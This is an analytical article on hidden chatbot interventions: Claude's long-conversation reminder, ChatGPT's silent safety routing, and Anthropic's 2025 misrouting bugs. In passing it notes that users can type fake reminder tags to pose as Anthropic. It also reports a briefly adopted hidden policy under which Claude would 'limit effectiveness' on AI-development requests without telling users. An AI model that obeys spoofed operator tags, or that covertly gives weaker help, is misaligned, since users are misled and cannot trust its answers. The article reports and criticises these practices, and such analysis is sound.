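The Opus 4.7 prompt lists six reminders that Anthropic may send: the long-conversation reminder and five others (image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder and ip_reminder). Anthropic sends one when the user's message triggers a classifier (a program that sorts messages by type) or when "some other condition" applies. Only the long-conversation reminder comes with an explanation. The prompt also includes a promise that Anthropic will never use a reminder to loosen Claude's restrictions, and a warning that users can type similar tags to pretend that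 their text came from Anthropic.

Anthropic keeps old prompts online, so readers can follow how its description of the reminder changed:

| Date of prompt | Model | Description of the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | None |
| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Claude may forget its instructions, so reminders may appear |
| 19 November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | The same, beside a list of the five other reminders |
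| 18 January 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sixth on the list; helps Claude remember its instructions |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | The same |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | Shorter; helps Claude keep its instructions |
| 9 November 2026 | Opus 5 | The same as for Fable 5 |

The last two entries come from two translated Anthropic pages, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), where the prompts themselves are in English. The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same sentence, so the reminder was still documented as part of the product a few weeks ago.

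### The text that users copied

None of these prompts contains the reminder's wording, which is known only from copies that users posted. Users could copy it because Claude's apps can display the model's reasoning, where the reminder sometimes appeared. Fitzgerald quotes four passages from the reminder in *The Long Conversation Problem*, an article for designers.

A fuller copy has eight paragraphs and a little over 500 words. It tells Claude not to open a reply by praising the user's question or idea, to limit emojis, and to avoid describing actions between asterisks, as people do in role-play. It also tells Claude to evaluate the user's theories critically, give honest feedback, and break character if a long role-play seems to be confusing the user about what Claude is. Other paragraphs cover self-destructive behaviour and signs of mania, psychosis or "loss of attachment with reality".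 Claude should raise such concerns openly, may suggest professional help, and should stay alert to growing detachment "even if the conversation begins with seemingly harmless thinking".

All eight paragraphs are in the Opus 4.1 system prompt of 5 August 2025, word for word except for one missing sentence, so Anthropic almost certainly wrote them. The match is weaker evidence that Anthropic sent them as a reminder, because a model asked for its hidden instructions could have recited the same passages from its system prompt. The copies are believable because Anthropic later confirmed the reminder's name and position, but it did not confirm their exact text.

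Complaints started before that confirmation. Codependent AI, a site run by Mary Vale and the AI persona she calls Simon, dates her first post about the problem to 10 September 2025. The first prompt to mention the reminder, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 19 days later.

The word "reminder" fits Opus 4.1 better than Sonnet 4.5. For Opus 4.1, the text repeated existing rules. Sonnet 4.5's published prompt no longer contained the paragraphs on praise, critical evaluation, honest feedback and role-play. If Anthropic was still sending the text that users had copied, more than half of it would have been new to Sonnet 4.5, or at least absent from that prompt, and would have changed the model's rules partway through a conversation.

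Codependent AI reports, citing public accounts and other users, that Anthropic made the reminder much gentler after a petition in late 2025. Without a published text, nobody outside the company can check this. The system prompts did move in that direction. In November 2025, Anthropic added that "reasonable disagreements" with Claude should not count as detachment from reality. By June 2026, the Fable 5 prompt instructed Claude to avoid claims about anyone's mental state and not to name a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned, though it still instructed Claude to share concerns about signs of psychosis. Both changes address critics' complaints, but Anthropic gives no reasons for them in the prompts.

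### Why it feels like a change of personality

In the earlier example of a chat that fills a 200,000-token window, about 159,000 tokens of conversation, including 159 of Claude's own replies, separate the system prompt from the user's message at turn 160. If those replies are warm and full of praise, they serve as examples for the next one, and a rule against praise in the system prompt has to outweigh all of them.

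The reminder avoids most of that competition because it comes after the whole history, just before the reply. At 500 words, or roughly 700 tokens, it would also be more than three times as long as the 200-token message it follows, so most of the newest "user" turn would be Anthropic's text.

The reminder that Ding and colleagues tested partly supports this account, but it worked only slightly better in a user's message than in the system prompt. Repeating an instruction may help as much as moving it into a user's message.

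The text's position may also change what it seems to mean. A paragraph about psychosis that reads as general policy at the start of a conversation could look like a comment on a user's message about a new theory of physics if it came directly after that message. Nobody has tested whether Claude reads it that way, but that would explain why some users felt accused.

A user has no such context. In one message, Claude uses emojis and calls the plot twist brilliant, and in the next it does neither and lists the plot's weaknesses. The change is abrupt because eight paragraphs of instructions take effect at once, whereas drift can build up over many messages. With Opus 4.1, the new manner may have been closer to what Anthropic had asked for from the first message, but it would still seem like a different Claude to a user comparing it with the previous hour.

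### The dispute over the reminder

Fitzgerald argues that the reminder turns a collaborator into a hostile critic, and that users who find it in Claude's reasoning feel watched and judged. One user quoted in the article says every sufficiently long conversation had become an argument about the reminders. If so, Claude wasn't following the instruction in its system prompt to continue normally when a reminder is irrelevant.

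The article's remedy is inconsistent. Fitzgerald wants safety measures to work invisibly, but also wants Anthropic to explain changes in behaviour, ask for consent and let users opt out. Hiding the reminder text from Claude's reasoning would spare some users an unpleasant discovery, but it would also prevent them from finding out why the chatbot had changed.

Vale writes about companionship with Claude. At three one morning in September 2025, she was in a vulnerable state and talking with Claude, which was playing the role of Simon. Claude dropped the role, suggested that her attachment to it might be a delusion, and recommended professional help. A few hours later she explained the role-play and why she found it steadying, and Claude resumed the role. She concludes that the reminder does less damage when the user has already explained clearly in the conversation what they are doing.

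Her story is evidence of how such an episode feels, but it can't establish the cause. The system prompts of the time already told Claude to watch for detachment from reality, so Claude might have reacted the same way without a reminder. The post also names the model as Sonnet 4.5, which can't be right if the episode came before 10 September, since Anthropic's first prompt for that model is dated 29 September. Parts of the post describe, in Simon's voice, what receiving a reminder is like, but a model generated those passages about itself, and they don't show what was in its input. The post's claim that certain words trigger the reminder is also unconfirmed.

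The first argument for some kind of reminder is instruction drift, which Li, Liu and colleagues measured in older models. A chatbot's gradual failure to follow its rules is most worrying when the user is unwell, as in Llama 3.3 70B's simulated conversation with a distressed user. A delusion can also grow over hundreds of messages, none of which a filter would catch, while the history fills with the chatbot's agreement. Conversation length is a crude trigger for a reminder, but it is related to this danger.

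The disagreement is largely about how often Claude raises concerns with the wrong people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 10,000 long chats involve someone who is losing touch with reality, and that with the reminder, Claude raises concerns in 40 of those 50 and wrongly in 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199. The reminder would work well for the people it is meant to help, but about five out of six users who heard that they might be unwell would be fine. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how many of the 40 Claude would have noticed anyway from its system prompt.

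Neither Fitzgerald nor Vale compared chats with and without the reminder, and Anthropic's prompts include no figures on its effect. Ding and colleagues' experiment is the nearest thing to a measurement, but it used different text and tested a different outcome. An outsider could measure the reminder's effect more directly by using the programming interface to have the same Claude model answer the last message of recorded conversations, each in three versions. One version would end with the reminder text that users copied, one with neutral text of the same length, and one with nothing added. The neutral text would control for the interruption itself, as the unit conversions did in Ding and colleagues' tests. The test would need both ordinary chats and chats with signs of delusion, and its results would apply only to the 2025 wording.

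### Claude tells people to go to bed

In spring 2026, many users reported that Claude kept ending its replies by telling them to go to bed. Fortune (2026) quoted one Reddit user whom Claude had told to get some rest and continue in the morning. Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (2026), which is based largely on the Fortune article, also describes a morning conversation in which several replies in a row ended with lines such as "Sleep. For real this time".

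Despite Noqta's headline, Anthropic had not explained the behaviour. Fortune asked the company for comment and got no immediate reply. In a post on X, Sam McAllister, a member of Anthropic's staff, called the habit a "bit of a character tic" and wrote, "We're aware of this and hoping to fix it in future models". According to Noqta, McAllister also said that Claude was often wrong about the time and could be too coddling.

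Users had suggested that Anthropic wanted to protect their health or to save computing power. Fortune thought both explanations unlikely, because Claude receives no information about how much a person uses it and because Anthropic had just arranged for more computing capacity. Fortune's first reason is not very strong, because Claude can tell from the conversation itself that a chat is long.

Claude's advice to sleep could come from its system prompt. From November 2025, the prompt included an instruction to care for the user's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", which Claude could be applying too eagerly. But the wellbeing section of the Opus 4.7 prompt doesn't mention sleep, rest or breaks.

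Noqta suggests that the long-conversation reminder could strengthen the same tendency by repeating instructions about wellbeing. The 2025 copies don't mention sleep either, though they do ask Claude to make sure that the user is "approaching things in a healthy way". If the reminder were the main cause, the bedtime remarks should start abruptly once a chat reaches a certain length. Noqta also reports them after short coding sessions, which counts against this explanation. Leo Derikiants, head of a company called Mind Simulation Lab, suggested to Fortune that Claude might be wrapping up because its context window was nearly full. The short sessions count against that explanation too, because they don't come close to filling the window.

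Training is the remaining possible explanation. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Fortune that Claude was probably repeating phrases about sleep from its training text. Noqta adds that Claude may guess the hour from the kind of conversation, so a long struggle with a bug may suggest that the user has been up all night. Noqta's claim that the model has no clock needs qualifying, because Anthropic says that the app's system prompt supplies the current date at the start of every conversation, and the placeholder in the published prompt is called "currentDateTime". Claude may therefore have been given the time and not used it, or been given a time that was hours out of date.

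McAllister's hope for a fix in future models also suggests that the behaviour comes from training. Anthropic can edit a system prompt or a reminder without releasing a new model, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026, so it would presumably have changed a sentence in either one if that were the cause. Noqta reports the same behaviour in Claude Code, which doesn't use the chat app's system prompt. That would also be consistent with training as the cause, but Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, as Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, so an instruction there could have a similar effect.

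According to Noqta, some users stopped the remarks with a short instruction of their own. This doesn't identify the cause, since an instruction can suppress a habit whatever its cause. A better test would be to run the same long conversations through the programming interface, with no system prompt and no reminder, and count how often Claude says goodnight. If it did so about as often as in the app, training would be enough to explain the habit. Neither McAllister's post nor the users' reports included such a count.

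## ChatGPT's switch to another model in sensitive chats

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. That model's replies appeared in the same conversation. By contrast, Anthropic's reminder adds instructions, but the same Claude model keeps writing the replies.

### From advance notice to confirmation

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) described the underlying problem. Safeguards worked best in short exchanges, and in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but break its own rules many messages later. "Degrade" is loose wording, because only the model's input changes during a conversation, but the effect resembles the drift in the earlier experiments.

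A week later, on 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a remedy. OpenAI planned to send conversations with signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model, whatever model the user had selected. It would use ChatGPT's existing router, which already chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reported that the company was also facing a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

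The routing began on the last weekend of September. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reported that users had noticed an unfamiliar model, gpt-5-chat-safety, answering their GPT-4o chats. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the routing, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Turley wrote that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that it chose the model separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

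OpenAI had therefore given notice that it would switch models in cases of acute distress, but not for emotional topics in general. Few conversations involve acute distress, but a breakup or a funeral scene in a novel could count as an emotional topic. OpenAI also gave this notice in a blog post, and ChatGPT didn't alert users when it switched models.

The replacement model soon changed too. On 3 October, in a post quoted in BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* (2025), OpenAI announced that sensitive parts of conversations would go to an updated GPT-5 Instant, a fast model. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the change applied to people who had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. OpenAI wanted quicker replies and was presumably confident the update made up for the lack of reasoning.

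The replacement model has to handle the same long history that weakened the first model's safeguards. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

### Why GPT-4o users objected

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports. Some users had grown attached to it, and others preferred it for creative work. Many of the people whose chats OpenAI rerouted in September were therefore paying for GPT-4o, and they could not turn the routing off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one of them calling the model menu "basically UI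 theater".

OpenAI had evidence that GPT-4o handled crises worse than the new GPT-5 model. For its October post, clinicians compared the two models' answers in difficult conversations about mental health and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. The results support switching models for someone in danger, but they provide little evidence about whether an affectionate message to a chatbot needs a different model.

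### The same history in another voice

Suppose GPT-4o has been writing the story of Ines, the locksmith, in a dry first-person voice. At message 140, the user writes that the last chapter made them cry and asks for a scene about the night her brother Tomas drowned. The router sends this message to the safety model, which receives the same history and can still get details like the brother's name and the green coat right. But it may drop the dry voice, end the scene before the drowning, and ask whether the user is all right. The router then sends the next message, about a lock, back to GPT-4o.

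The effect can last after the chat returns to GPT-4o, because the cautious reply stays in the history and GPT-4o may continue in the same manner, as if it had written that reply.

Forgetting has almost the opposite effect to a change of model. Tomas comes back to life, but the narrator sounds the same as before. In a long personal conversation, a forgetful chatbot might get the name of the user's dog wrong in its usual affectionate tone. A replacement model might remember the dog but sound like a stranger.

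If the replacement model has a smaller context window, the product has to cut more of the history, so the chatbot can lose facts as well as change its manner. A hidden reminder such as Claude's can also change a chatbot's manner and its willingness to help within a single reply. An abrupt change with the facts intact therefore suggests that the operator intervened, but doesn't show whether it switched models or added a reminder.

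*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) used nine models to measure the effect of one model taking over a conversation from another. In each test, one model wrote every reply except the last, and a second model wrote the last one. The effect of the switch was the second model's score in that test minus its score when it had written the whole conversation itself.

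One task was a series of ten questions about a passage that stayed in the input throughout. The score for the last answer changed by at most about 4.5 points out of 100. In the other task, each of three messages added instructions, such as on length and format. The success rate changed by between −8 and +13 percentage points. On each task, about a quarter of the 72 pairings had a statistically clear effect, far more than chance would produce.

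The biggest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 started and the small model GPT-5-nano finished. Part of this gain may reflect Sonnet's performance, since the score also depended on how well the first model had followed the earlier instructions. Switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference to results on the questions about the passage but changed success at following the instructions by up to 10.6 points.

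These results fit the idea that a switch affects facts less than habits, although the two tasks differ too much to compare directly. Khraishi and colleagues also think a model taking over sometimes sticks to its predecessor's answers instead of rechecking the passage, so it may inherit mistakes as well as facts. They didn't test GPT-4o or OpenAI's safety model, and neither task measured voice.

### What the browser data showed

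ChatGPT's web page receives some data with each reply that it doesn't display. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined these data for 48 exchanges from one user. In the rerouted exchanges, the model-name field contained "gpt-5-chat-safety", and another field recorded that an automatic switcher was on. The model name is much better evidence of a switch than a change of tone, because it came from OpenAI's own system.

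Lex also found two similar requests that went to different models. GPT-5 answered the request "Distil that last reply for me", while the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot. Neither message contains any sign of distress, so the router sometimes acted on harmless messages.

Lex also concludes that any emotional or personal message triggers the switch. Lex looked for what the rerouted exchanges had in common, but testing the conclusion would also require counting the emotional messages that the router left alone. The two requests differ in both the praise and the name, and they came at different points in the conversation, so either the wording or the preceding text could have caused the different results. A better test would send each version twenty times from copies of the same conversation. Lex's data also come from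 chats set to GPT-5, so they don't show how often OpenAI rerouted GPT-4o users.

The Decoder reported that other users had confirmed similar results and had also found a second hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to handle requests for something possibly illegal.

### Whether length triggered the switch

A subscriber described a different pattern on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*. ChatGPT switched to a more restricted GPT-5 after a long discussion, "usually when we get past the temporary context window", and then stayed on that model whatever the user selected or talked about. OpenAI's support staff attributed this to the safety routing test, but the subscriber suspected a bug.

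The post doesn't explain how the subscriber knew that the window was full. Even if they were right, the timing would not show that length had triggered the switch, because a router that ignores length is still more likely to switch models at some point in a long chat than in a short one. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary messages (an invented figure), the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% in a chat of 10 messages, 55% in one of 160 and 78% in one of 300. Long chats also tend to become more personal, which makes a switch more likely.

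As with Claude's reminder, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases. In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, 0.03% signs of emotional reliance and 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania. Together, that is at most nine messages in 10,000. The hypothetical false-alarm rate used earlier would add about 50 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection has to tolerate some false alarms.

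The persistent switch is harder to reconcile with Turley's description. The router may have considered the earlier conversation as well as the newest message, so that an old passage kept triggering it. The subscriber may also have reached a usage limit, which is more likely in a long session, or may have been right about the bug. Length could still have contributed directly, since OpenAI had just said that its safeguards weakened in long exchanges, but neither the September notice nor Turley's statement lists it as a trigger. A long chat about an unemotional topic, such as spreadsheet formulas, would be a useful test. If ChatGPT switched models there too, length would be a much better explanation than emotion.

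### What became of GPT-4o and the router

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and the percentage would presumably be higher among subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline. OpenAI kept the model available to programmers.

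OpenAI had already withdrawn the router for difficult questions from most users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes OpenAI's note of 11 December 2025, which announced the end of automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. According to a source in WIRED's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), the router had reduced the number of daily users, and most people don't want to wait for a slower answer. Storyboard18 reported that the change also ended the rerouting of sensitive chats, and that OpenAI considered GPT-5.2 Instant good enough to handle them. That account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October change, which had already moved many of those chats to an Instant model.

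By May 2026, OpenAI was also changing what the model read. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In tests across several conversations, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. OpenAI doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct them, so they are another backend injection that the operator has announced but does not display.

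Outsiders can't easily tell whether ChatGPT still switches models in emotional chats, as it did in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, describes extra checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests and automatic switches when a user reaches a usage limit, but doesn't mention emotional topics.

### Visible and silent switches in 2026

A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's coding assistant in February 2026. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user of GPT-5.3-Codex wrote that it had become slower and felt different, and posted a log that listed GPT-5.2 as the model answering. OpenAI was rerouting accounts that its systems had flagged for possible risky cybersecurity work. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company then added messages to tell users when this happened. The log doesn't show why this user's requests went to GPT-5.2.

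Anthropic used both visible and hidden safeguards when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable passed some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and users were told when it did. Users were not told when safeguards applied to requests about developing advanced AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that researchers found this policy in a 319-page safety document. Anthropic reversed it on 10 June and apologised.

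The hidden safeguard may not have switched models. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as a switch, but Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the policy's phrase "limit effectiveness". If the same model had given worse answers, a label with the model's name would not have revealed the safeguard.

Claude's switches are now much easier to see than ChatGPT's were in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app displays a notice, labels the reply with the model that wrote it, and lets users turn automatic switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Unlike the routing Turley described, the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

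Length does matter indirectly here, because Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memories and old messages. A question about poisons for chapter three of a thriller could trigger a switch, and the same question could trigger another if the user returns to Fable to write the wedding in chapter nine. Such cases should have become rarer since August, when Anthropic narrowed its biology checks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this change cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing.

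### Whether users should know

Anthropic justified not telling users by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower, raise fewer false alarms and be ready sooner. This argument has some force when the user is trying to build a weapon. But Anthropic made its biology and cybersecurity switches visible from the start, even though misuse in those areas could be catastrophic, so secrecy can't have been essential.

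In emotional conversations, the best argument for switching models silently is that a notice about a safety system could feel like an accusation or rejection to someone who has just confided in a chatbot. The notice might also lead a person in danger to reword their message until the old model came back.

If users aren't told about a switch, though, they can't report one made by mistake, and they may blame their own writing or decide that the model has got worse. People who pay for a particular model can also reasonably expect to be told when they aren't getting it. OpenAI's compromise was to have ChatGPT name the model when asked, which helps only users who already suspect a switch, and only if the answer is correct.

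A small label with the model's name would tell users about a switch without suggesting that they are unwell. In August 2025, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT had a similar feature, which showed users which model had written a reply when they hovered over the Regenerate button. Lex found the safety model's name in the browser data, but it is unclear whether the button also showed it.

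## The misrouted Claude requests of August and September 2025

In August 2025, some messages to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers and got worse answers. A label with the model's name would not have helped users, because the model replying was still the Sonnet 4 they had chosen. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, describes this fault and two others that overlapped with it.

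### Short requests on long-context servers

Anthropic had configured separate servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. From 5 August, a routing bug sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, including short ones that belonged elsewhere, to those servers. After Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available machines, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it in its own products on 16 September.

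About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. Kellogg, a blogger who went through the report point by point, wondered whether this meant the service was not stateless. It doesn't have to, because caching is reason enough to keep a conversation on one machine, though Anthropic doesn't say whether that was its reason.

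Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 requests in one session, and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. If the router chose a server separately for each request, about 550 users would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one or two. If it kept each session on one server, eight users would get 100 bad answers each and the other 992 would get none. The total is 800 bad answers either way. Anthropic's routing was somewhere in between, so one programmer could get many bad answers in a week while a colleague with the same subscription got none.

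The 30% figure includes both users who had a single misrouted message and users whose work was disrupted for a week, and Anthropic did not publish how the messages were distributed among users. Sticky routing may have helped keep the figure down. Coding assistants send a new request after almost every action, so if each request had been routed independently, most regular users of Sonnet 4 would probably have encountered the fault within a month.

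### Two faults in choosing words

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, or an obvious syntax error in the code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison (2025) calculated from Anthropic's first notice that the Opus 4.1 problem had lasted 56.5 hours.

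The other fault came from a change, made on 25 or 26 August, to the code that picks each token. Claude draws each token at random from the most likely candidates. The code found these candidates with a fast, approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. If the model gave the right name, "Ana", a 95% probability and the code dropped it, Claude might write "Maria" instead. The bug surfaced when Anthropic removed an older workaround that had hidden it. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

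### A hypothesis about stretched positions

Anthropic did not say why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Outsiders have hypothesized that the cause was the way those servers encoded each token's position, but Anthropic's report doesn't mention position encodings.

Many language models use rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. For each token, the model rotates pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position. The difference between two tokens' angles indicates how far apart they are. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns about 57 degrees per token, which helps the model tell neighbouring tokens apart. The slowest pairs take tens of thousands of tokens to complete one turn, so they can indicate long distances.

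Training on sequences of up to 200,000 tokens doesn't expose a model to the angles that occur beyond that point. The simplest remedy is to divide every position by five, so that token 1,000,000 gets the angles of token 200,000. But neighbouring tokens then differ by only about 11 degrees on the fastest pair, which makes their order harder for the model to detect. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by leaving the fast pairs unchanged and slowing only the slower ones.

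Their method still needs a stretching factor, and they warn that a fixed one may lower performance on shorter inputs. The alternative is to recalculate it for each input:

factor = max(1, input length ÷ trained length)

For a model with a trained length of 200,000 tokens, recalculating the factor from the request's length gives a 10,000-token request a factor of 1, which changes nothing, and a 600,000-token request a factor of 3. A server with the factor fixed at 5 applies 5 to both. Recalculating complicates caching because a new factor changes the encoding of every earlier token, so an operator could reasonably prefer a fixed factor and a separate group of servers for long requests.

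Alibaba's Qwen team gives a similar warning about its open model Qwen3-Next. The common open-source programs for running the model stretch its context window by a fixed factor, which may hurt performance on shorter texts, so the team advises turning on stretching only for long ones. If Anthropic's long-context servers worked this way, they would have applied stretching to the misrouted short requests, against Qwen's advice.

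The harm probably depends on the task. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) shows mathematically that stretching works when the relevant connections in a long text are a scaled-up version of those in a short one, and that otherwise it can blur details the task needs. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) cites work in which simple stretching impaired precise matching between nearby tokens. Programming relies heavily on such matching, for example with brackets and variable names. But Qwen3-Next scored 98.5% on 4,000-token inputs in a long-context test with stretching on, so a fixed stretching factor doesn't ruin every short task.

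Kellogg guessed instead that the long-context servers ran a differently trained version of Sonnet 4. Measures to save memory on those servers could also have lowered quality. The symptoms users reported fit any of these explanations, but Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the configuration.

### How many tries it takes to meet the fault

If a share *p* of requests is misrouted and each request is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* requests is misrouted is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

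| Sonnet 4 requests | Share misrouted | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Over 748,000 |

With sticky routing, a tester has to send each request in a separate session. If all 373 requests were in one conversation and the router never moved it, the chance of hitting the fault would be 0.8% instead of 95%. Even separate sessions may not be independent. OpenAI chooses a machine based on the opening tokens of a request, so two new conversations with the same system prompt can go to the same machine. Anthropic doesn't say what its router bases the choice on.

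The tester must also recognise a bad answer, and servers that work correctly give bad answers too. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker, built in response to Anthropic's report, that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. The success rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points over 50 tasks, or 2.3 points over 1,400, before the tracker counts the change as statistically significant.

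Suppose tasks fail 20 percentage points more often on the wrong server (an invented figure). If 16% of tasks land there, the average success rate falls by 3.2 points, which the tracker could detect in about a month if the fault lasted that long. If only 0.8% do, the drop is 0.16 points, and the tracker would need nearly 300,000 tasks to detect it. A user stuck on the wrong server might notice within an afternoon, but would have no easy way to show that it was more than bad luck.

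### Why Anthropic took so long

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, first acknowledged the Sonnet 4 problem on 9 September, five weeks after the routing bug appeared.

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers spot-check the change, and tries it on a small group. None of this caught the faults, partly, Anthropic says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that wrote a broken line of code and then repaired it would get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the finished program, though a user would have seen the mistake. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it did not at first connect them with that day's load balancing change. The three faults also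 produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed contradictory.

Anthropic's privacy rules, which most users would want to keep, slowed the search further. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers. The continuous checks matter most for the routing bug, because a test that bypasses the live router can't detect a routing error. Anthropic also began checking new releases for unexpected characters.

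InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks of single pieces of code. His criticism applies best to the token-selection fault. Checking that the most likely token is still on the list takes much less computation than running a benchmark. But a simple check could have missed this bug, because it came and went depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running.

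Two months later, Anthropic fixed another fault much faster. IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025) reproduces a notice about a fault that began on 3 November, affected a small fraction of outputs and ended within 20 hours. That is encouraging, but Anthropic had also reversed the Opus 4.1 fault within three days, before it promised any changes.

### Whether quality falls when servers are busy

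The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that users had suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude or quietly changing the model. The suspicion was understandable, since Anthropic had capacity problems through much of July and August, according to a post by its head of reliability, Todd Underwood, quoted by InfoQ. In its own report, Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". It repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models when it reported on the Claude Code fault of spring 2026.

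The denial covers deliberate reductions, but attempts to run Claude more efficiently did lower its quality by accident. A speed optimisation corrupted output, and a shortcut caused faulty token selection. Anthropic has since replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which is slightly slower. The shortcut failed only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a machine processes together). Batch sizes commonly vary with traffic, so a bug like this could affect some times of day more than others without anyone having decided to save money. Anthropic's report has no hourly breakdown that would show whether this happened.

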